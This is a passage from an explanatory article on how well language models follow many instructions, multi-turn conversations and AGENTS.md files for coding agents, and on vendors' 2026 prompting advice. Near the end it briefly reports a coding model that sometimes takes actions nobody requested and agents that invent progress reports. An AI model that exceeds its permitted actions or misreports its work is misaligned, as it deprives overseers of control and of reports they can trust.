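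The optimiser dropped about half of the requirements overall and 77% of those about format, which models tend to meet anyway. Whether a dropped requirement is met depends on the model's defaults, which can change with the next update. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend continuously checking the full list, including the requirements that the prompt omits, and choosing again which ones to state when the model changes.

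The average also gives every requirement the same weight. An optimiser that maximises it would give up the visa warning for a slightly more enthusiastic tone. A developer would do better to keep the few requirements whose violation does real damage and let the optimiser choose among the others.

### The chance of meeting every requirement

An average of 85% sounds respectable, but it says little about how many itineraries are free of faults. Suppose that the adviser meets each of 20 requirements 98% of the time and that failures are independent. The chance that one itinerary meets all 20 is

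0.98²⁰ = 0.67

so a third of users get an itinerary with at least one fault. At 95% per requirement, the chance is only 36%. The same multiplication applies to long arithmetic procedures.

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested how well this multiplication predicts real results. They gave ten models writing tasks with up to ten instructions and programming tasks with up to six, and used programs to check whether each answer followed them. For six of the models, they multiplied the success rates measured when each instruction was given alone. With ten instructions, this prediction differed from the actual share of answers that followed every instruction by 0.34 on average. When they instead used each instruction's success rate with the other nine also in the prompt, the error fell to 0.02.

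GPT-4o shows the difference. According to Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, its average success rate in that study was 0.94 for a single instruction and 0.85 for each of ten. The two predictions for ten instructions are

0.94¹⁰ = 0.54

0.85¹⁰ = 0.20

and the true share was 0.21. Multiplication therefore works fairly well, which suggests that failures within an answer are close to independent once the list is fixed. The mistake is to assume that an instruction is as easy to follow in a list as it is on its own.

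One of the programming instructions limited the length of each line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time when it was the only instruction, but 2% of the time when five others were added. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 99% to 20%. One of the other instructions was to include the text of a software licence, which models may well write in long lines. If so, the models failed because the limit became harder to meet, more than because they forgot it.

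Harada and colleagues also found that an LLM judge can overestimate how often answers follow every instruction. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, rated 65.7% of answers as following all ten instructions, but a program counted only 21.3%. A developer who monitors a travel adviser with an LLM judge should therefore validate the judge on answers that must meet many requirements, where its errors may be largest.

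### How many instructions newer models can follow

Kutomanov objects that most research on this question uses ordinary instructions, which all apply to the same text. Adding one can make the others harder to follow, so the number of instructions reflects the difficulty of the task as well as the load on the model.

Kutomanov instead uses a task in which the instructions cannot interfere with one another. The prompt contains a meaningless stream of short nouns and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", which tells the model to replace every "lake" with "stone". The model must leave words not covered by a rule unchanged. No word appears in two rules, and every replacement is either right or wrong. Kutomanov defines a model's instruction capacity as the largest number of rules at which it still makes a given share of the replacements correctly.

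GPT-4o mini could follow 37 or 38 rules at a success rate of 95%, but only 18 or 19 when the rules covered every word in the text. Many answers would still be faulty at a 95% success rate. If the errors were independent, a text with 37 replacements would be entirely correct only 15% of the time.

Kutomanov's October 2026 study measured only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the method is more useful than the number. The method also doesn't yet show how many word replacements a visa warning is equivalent to. Kutomanov hopes to use such measurements to estimate the load of ordinary prompts, but has not yet done so.

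Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested more recent models in July 2026. The models had to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. Five rules were always the same: a word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word, the closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. The table gives the share of essays that broke no rule, out of 160 essays for each combination of model and number of rules.

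| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Newer models are better at following short lists of instructions. GPT-4o followed all ten of Harada and colleagues' instructions only 21% of the time, while Sonnet 5 followed all ten of Eliav's 94% of the time. The rules were different, though, and many of Eliav's were probably easier. With a list of 20, like the travel adviser's, a sixth to two-thirds of essays still had at least one failure.

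The fall was steeper than multiplication alone would explain. If each rule had been as easy to follow among 40 as among 20, Sonnet 5 would have produced a perfect essay in about 56% of cases (0.75²), but it did so in only 24%. Eliav also found that with 80 rules, the models almost never followed all five of the fixed rules together. The extra rules evidently made the old ones harder to follow. This could be a limit of the models, but having to include dozens of required words also makes it harder to keep a short essay within its word count.

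Presenting the rules differently did not solve the problem. Eliav compared bulleted markdown, plain text, continuous prose and a table, and found no format that was reliably best. Format mattered most clearly for Gemini. With 40 rules, the share it followed was 18.1 points lower in prose than in plain text. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message changed the share followed by up to 8.7 points with 160 rules, but it helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5.

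Eliav suggests that developers redesign a prompt once it has about 40 simultaneous instructions, for example by checking answers in a second pass or by splitting the rules over several turns. This is reasonable, but Eliav did not test whether either helps. Splitting instructions over several turns also has a drawback, at least when the user does it without warning.

### The same details over several turns

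Many users don't give all the details at once. Someone may ask the travel adviser to plan a week in China, mention later that they are bringing a toddler, and later still that they can't spend more than £2,000. Laban and Hayashi tested how receiving the same information gradually affects a model's performance.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" splits complete instructions into pieces called shards, as in its test of rewording. In one school problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and later messages add the other facts one at a time. Since 8 snowballs melt every hour, Jay gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will answer 3 hours and then have to abandon that answer.

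GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. It chose the shard that best fitted the conversation, so it could respond to a question from the model under test. That model had no warning that more details would follow. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or no shards were left. Laban and Hayashi scored each conversation by its best attempt, which gave the model several chances instead of one.

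The experiment tested 15 models on 600 instructions across six tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school mathematics problems, describing tables and summarising documents. The researchers ran each instruction ten times per model in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

Performance was on average 39% lower, in relative terms, when models received the instruction over several turns than when they received the original instruction. GPT-4.1's score dropped from 91.7 to 70.7 in mathematics and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Rewording explains little of this, because the models did almost as well with all the shards in one message as with the original instruction. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. Their replies were also longer, and Laban and Hayashi found that longer replies tended to contain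 more assumptions, which a model could later confuse with what the user had said.

### Ability and unreliability

Laban and Hayashi divide the loss into two parts. For the scores S from ten runs of one instruction, they define

aptitude = the 90th percentile of S

unreliability = the 90th percentile of S − the 10th percentile of S

Aptitude measures how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability measures the gap between its best and worst runs. Over several turns, aptitude fell by only about 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi conclude that the models mostly became less reliable rather than less able.

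The split between aptitude and unreliability is less informative than it looks, because four of the six tasks are marked right or wrong. A model that solves a problem in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it solves the problem in anywhere from two to eight runs, both values are 100 under the usual way of calculating percentiles, although a user would care a great deal whether it succeeded twice or eight times. The small fall in aptitude therefore mainly means that the models could still succeed occasionally.

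The average is easier to interpret, and so are the models' mistakes in the conversations. Models often proposed a complete answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer after the user had contradicted it. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected the ones in between.

Repeating the information recovered only part of the lost performance. GPT-4o averaged 90.9 on four of the tasks when it received all the shards in one message, and 59.1 when it received them over several turns. The average rose to 65.3 when the user repeated all the earlier facts at every turn, and to 76.6 when the user instead restated everything once at the end. That final message contained all the information needed, so the earlier exchange must have caused the remaining 14-point gap, most likely because the model's own premature answers were still in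 the conversation.

Making the model's choice of tokens less random did not help much over several turns either. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 when it received the original instruction, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when it received the requirements over several turns. A small difference in an early reply can change the replies that follow.

In a smaller test with 31 instructions, splitting the information across even two messages made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini much less reliable. Translation was an exception. When a user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, neither model did noticeably worse, because new sentences hardly change the correct translation of the old ones. The travel adviser probably faces both kinds of request. It can add a restaurant for Thursday to an existing itinerary without changing the rest, but a budget of £2,000 may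 change the hotels, the trains and the number of cities.

Laban and Hayashi think models would do worse in real conversations, because their simulated user never changed its mind and always supplied everything in the end. But a real user can point out a wrong answer, which the simulated user was not meant to do. Laban and Hayashi also did not tell the models to wait for further details, and a system prompt with that instruction might have reduced the loss in performance.

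### Retests and training

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. The improvement may be smaller than it appears. The Decoder describes the new baseline as all the shards in a single message, and the original loss against that baseline was about 36%.

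Other tests also show slow progress in longer conversations. In Scale AI's *MultiChallenge Update*, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 65.67, and GPT-5.1 Thinking scored barely higher than GPT-5 Thinking (63.41 against 63.19). Models did worse at editing their own earlier answers than at following instructions or recalling information, which fits Laban and Hayashi's explanation. None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

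Training can reduce this problem. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to wait until it had all the details, then answer as if it had received the complete instruction at once. Its accuracy over several turns rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The exact gain is uncertain because the test had only about 100 instructions per task, but the 95% intervals for the two scores are far apart.

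Laban and Hayashi recommend that when a conversation has gone wrong, users ask the model to collect everything they have told it, then start a new conversation. A developer could build the same step into the travel adviser. When a user mentions the toddler and the budget, the software could put both into one complete request and send that to the model without the old itinerary. The user would still need to check the request, because a model that has been ignoring the budget may also leave it out there.

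## Standing instructions for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program, called a harness, that lets it run commands and read and change files. If a user types "fix the bug that logs people out", the model might first write a command that searches the code for "logout". The harness runs the command, adds the output to the model's input and runs the model again. This often repeats for dozens of steps until the model finishes the change.

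The user's sentence is a small part of what the model receives. The harness also supplies a system prompt and descriptions of the available tools. Most harnesses look in the repository, the folder that holds a project's code, for a file called AGENTS.md (CLAUDE.md in Anthropic's Claude Code) and add its text too. Developers use this file to explain how the project is organised, which commands to run and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public repositories have one, and several harnesses have a command that makes the agent write it. Like the travel adviser's system prompt, the file has to suit requests that its author has never seen, because an instruction that helps with one task is also included with every other task.

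### Success rates with and without a file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026) was the first large test of whether these files help. The researchers used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which come from popular Python projects without such files. They also built CTXBench, which has 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written one. Those files averaged 641 words. An agent solved a task if its change passed all the tests.

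The table shows the results on CTXBench. Sonnet 4.5 ran in Claude Code, the two GPT models in OpenAI's Codex, and the Qwen model in Qwen Code.

| Model | No file | File written by the model | File written by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

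On average, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 percentage points (p = 0.21), and the model-written files lowered it by about 2 (p = 0.37). On SWE-bench Lite, model-written files lowered success by half a point. The gain from the developers' files was 13 more solved tasks in 552 attempts, 11 of them from Qwen, the weakest model. That result is compatible with a true effect of anywhere from about −1 to +6 points, so the developers' files may help a little.

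The developers' files beat the model-written ones by 4.2 points (p = 0.038). But this was one of four comparisons, and a simple correction for that would raise the p-value to about 0.15.

The increase in cost is much clearer. Model-written files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. With the developers' files, GPT-5.2's average cost on CTXBench rose from $0.38 to $0.54.

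### Following the file without solving more tasks

The agents mostly followed the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With a file, they also ran more tests and searched and read more of the code. GPT-5.2 wrote 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens, which Gloaguen and colleagues take as a sign that the extra instructions made the tasks harder.

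The extra work had little effect on success, perhaps because the agents could already find what they needed. Eight of the 12 files written by developers contained an overview of the code, as did nearly all the files written by three of the four models. Yet agents with a file took about as many steps to reach the code that needed changing as agents without one. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps with a file, partly because it searched for the file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, even though its text was already in the prompt.

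Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether the files merely repeated other documentation by deleting that documentation, including the README files and example code. The model-written files then raised success by 2.7% on average for the three models in this test. Such a file may therefore be useful in a project with no other documentation, which could explain why some developers say that adding one helped.

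Gloaguen and colleagues also removed one kind of detail at a time from the model-written files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Removing the section on testing cut the average cost by 21% on CTXBench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite. The success rate fell by 1.5 points on CTXBench and rose by 3.4 points on SWE-bench Lite, but neither change was significant.

Passing tests is a narrow measure, though. If a file specifies a naming style, an agent that follows it has done what the developers wanted, but tests seldom check for this. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether these files make code easier to maintain. Gloaguen and colleagues still recommend the files for unusual conventions.

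Adding detail to the task description raised success rates far more than any repository file did. As a check on their method, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the SWE-bench descriptions to include the expected behaviour and a precise specification. Without any repository file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The model that rewrote the descriptions had seen the correct solutions, so it may have included hints despite being told not to.

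### A second test with two agents

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, run in July on newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, three times each under three conditions. The agents received no file, the full AGENTS.md text, or a set of topic pages they could open when needed.

| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
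|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic pages on request | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is significant, but the experiment could have missed a large effect. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point difference, and that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take at least 120 tasks. Most tasks were also so easy or so hard that an agent passed or failed them every time. The study agrees with Gloaguen and colleagues' results but adds little evidence for them.

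In one failure Khatri examines, the agent had to write code that renewed a login token before it expired. Its code instead waited for a request to fail and then tried again, which passed 109 tests and failed one. Khatri concludes that such failures come from a lack of skill, because no general fact about the repository would have prevented them. That seems right about repository facts, but adding "renew the token before it expires" to the request might have prevented this failure, so some of the others may also have come from underspecified tasks.

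One repository fact did seem to change how an agent worked. The AGENTS.md file for opshin, a compiler, included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and the average attempt time fell from 45 minutes to 34. Khatri found this pattern only after looking for an explanation of the shorter times, and it is based on at most five tasks, so it may be chance. It makes sense, though, because an agent can't tell how slow the tests are until it has run them.

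This suggests that the facts worth writing down are those that are hard or impossible to discover from the code. These might include a slow test suite, an old function that a customer's software still calls, or a folder that another program overwrites every night. Khatri did not test whether facts chosen this way would raise success and leaves the question open.

### How the companies' advice changed in 2026

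OpenAI and Anthropic had encouraged developers to use these files, but during 2026 they began telling developers to remove instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, which the blog gu-log (2026) was discussing by April 30, warns that old prompts often prescribe the process in too much detail because earlier models needed that detail. With GPT-5.5, this can "narrow the model's search space" or make answers mechanical. OpenAI recommends describing the desired result and letting the model decide how to reach it.

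OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, published on July 9 according to *Outcome-First Prompting* (2026), reports that leaner system prompts improved scores by roughly 10% to 15% in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, while reducing token use by 41% to 66% and cost by 33% to 67%. OpenAI calls the figures directional and tells developers to check them on their own tasks. It suggests starting with a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools, and running the same tests again.

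Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 24, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. The old prompt told the model to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. Complicated code may need a longer explanation, but Anthropic had accepted this limit because older models often wrote incorrect comments. The new prompt tells the model to match the surrounding code.

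Anthropic also found that its instructions contradicted one another. A single request could tell the model both to leave documentation as appropriate and not to add comments. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but doing so took effort. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* adds that instructions written for earlier models can make the newer model's output worse.

The guidance for later models is less one-sided. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions and more sensitive to files such as AGENTS.md. Unclear or conflicting guidance may make it stop early, so OpenAI strongly recommends checking these files and stating which instructions take priority. A stray instruction can therefore cause more problems in a model that follows instructions more closely, even if that model needs less guidance.

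OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises describing the project's conventions and any behaviour that existing code relies on. Its sample coding prompt has four fairly detailed rules, on matters such as when to reuse code and when to skip new tests. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives general advice for the company's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2. It recommends general instructions over prescribed steps, and reports that "think thoroughly" often leads to better reasoning than a plan written by a person.

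The same page shows that some behaviour is hard to control through the prompt. When Anthropic told Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating, the model still deliberated at medium effort and above. The company recommends lowering the effort setting instead.

### Outcome and method

An outcome instruction states what must be true when the work is finished, and a method instruction states how to get there. In the terms used for the jacket and the job offer, the first supplies criteria and the second a procedure. Here is an invented AGENTS.md instruction that consists almost entirely of method:

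> When you fix a bug, first read the README and every file in the module. Write a plan in PLAN.md. List every function that calls the one you will change, and check each one. Make the fix, run the full test suite, correct any failures and run it again. Finally, summarise every file you read.

An agent that followed this would read a whole module to correct a spelling mistake in an error message. It could also complete every step and still not know whether it was allowed to change what the function returns. A version that states the outcome might be:

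> A bug fix is finished when a test that failed because of the bug now passes and code that calls the changed function still works as before. The full test suite takes 20 minutes, so run only the tests for the affected module. Ask before changing the database schema.

The second version is shorter but no vaguer. It lets the agent decide what to read and whether to write a plan, but adds a definition of success, a fact about the tests and a limit on what the agent may do alone. It still prescribes one method, which tests to run, because the agent could not easily have worked that out.

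Because of this extra information, comparing the two versions would not show whether prescribed steps do harm. Similarly, the effect of guidance could not be separated from the effect of facts in Kim's rewrites. The companies' "before" and "after" prompts have the same problem.

### How much the companies' figures show

OpenAI and Anthropic can run far more tests than most outside researchers, and they see how people use their agents. But they are reporting on their own products, and neither gives the number of tasks, the margin of error or the full prompts it compared. OpenAI does not say how it chose its sample of runs, or whether "10–15%" means percentage points or a relative gain.

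The reports also do not isolate the effect of prescribing steps. OpenAI's advice on leaner prompts is to remove repeated instructions and examples and simplify tool descriptions. Some of the improvement may have come from removing contradictions or irrelevant tools. It is also hard to tell how much of Anthropic's 80% was deleted rather than moved. Anthropic moved its instructions for code review and verification into separate files, called skills, which the agent opens when needed, and moved instructions about tools into the tools' own descriptions. The model still has access to that detail, but not at the start of every task.

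"No measurable loss" depends on how small a loss the tests could measure. Suppose that an agent solves 70% of 500 tasks. If the results with the old and new prompts are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.029

or 2.9 points, so a real loss of two points would be indistinguishable from chance. A paired comparison would do better, but Anthropic does not report how precise its own was. And an absence of loss is not a gain. It shows at most that the deleted text had stopped being useful on those tests, which is still a good reason to delete it if the shorter prompt is cheaper.

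The independent evidence supports the claim about cost better than the claim about quality. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing section from model-written files, GPT-5.2 cost less to run but did not perform detectably better. Neither their study nor Khatri's found a reliable gain close to 10% from fewer instructions. However, both studies tested repository files rather than system prompts, and used older models than those the companies now describe.

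Developers with older or smaller models should be more careful about cutting instructions. Anthropic says its old rules were necessary for earlier models, and Qwen gained the most from the developers' files.

### Where both companies still ask for detail

Neither company recommends leaving everything to the model. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) points out that the agent has to guess whenever the prompt leaves a question open, and that longer tasks raise more such questions. A wrong guess early in a long task could spoil hours of work.

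OpenAI and Anthropic both advise developers to say which actions need approval. OpenAI suggests letting GPT-5.6 edit files within the scope of the task and run tests without asking, but requiring approval for destructive actions, purchases or changes to outside systems. It recommends stating this policy once, because repeating "ask first" can make the agent request permission for harmless steps. Anthropic recommends similar limits for Fable 5, which occasionally takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email.

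Facts about the project and a definition of success also belong in the prompt. Anthropic recommends spending most of CLAUDE.md on surprises in the code, such as a rule that all type definitions go in one file, and leaving out what the agent can see for itself. In its *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5, OpenAI asks developers to tell coding agents which tests they expect and what counts as acceptable work.

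Both companies also prescribe steps when the order matters. For example, a developer might need an agent to back up a database before changing it, and the finished change wouldn't show whether the agent had done so. Prescribing checks can also be worthwhile. Anthropic reports that telling Fable 5 to compare every progress claim with an actual tool result nearly eliminated invented reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. This fairly specific instruction about method apparently helps a model from the newest generation.

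The most detailed instructions are meant to prevent mistakes that could do serious harm. Anthropic gives developers a long passage to copy word for word if their agent handles payments, and another for applications that may receive questions about children's medicine doses. The medicine passage has different versions for different models, which suggests that exact wording still affects their behavior. Anthropic also warns that the payments passage guides the model but doesn't enforce anything, and tells developers to have a person approve every use of a tool that can move money.
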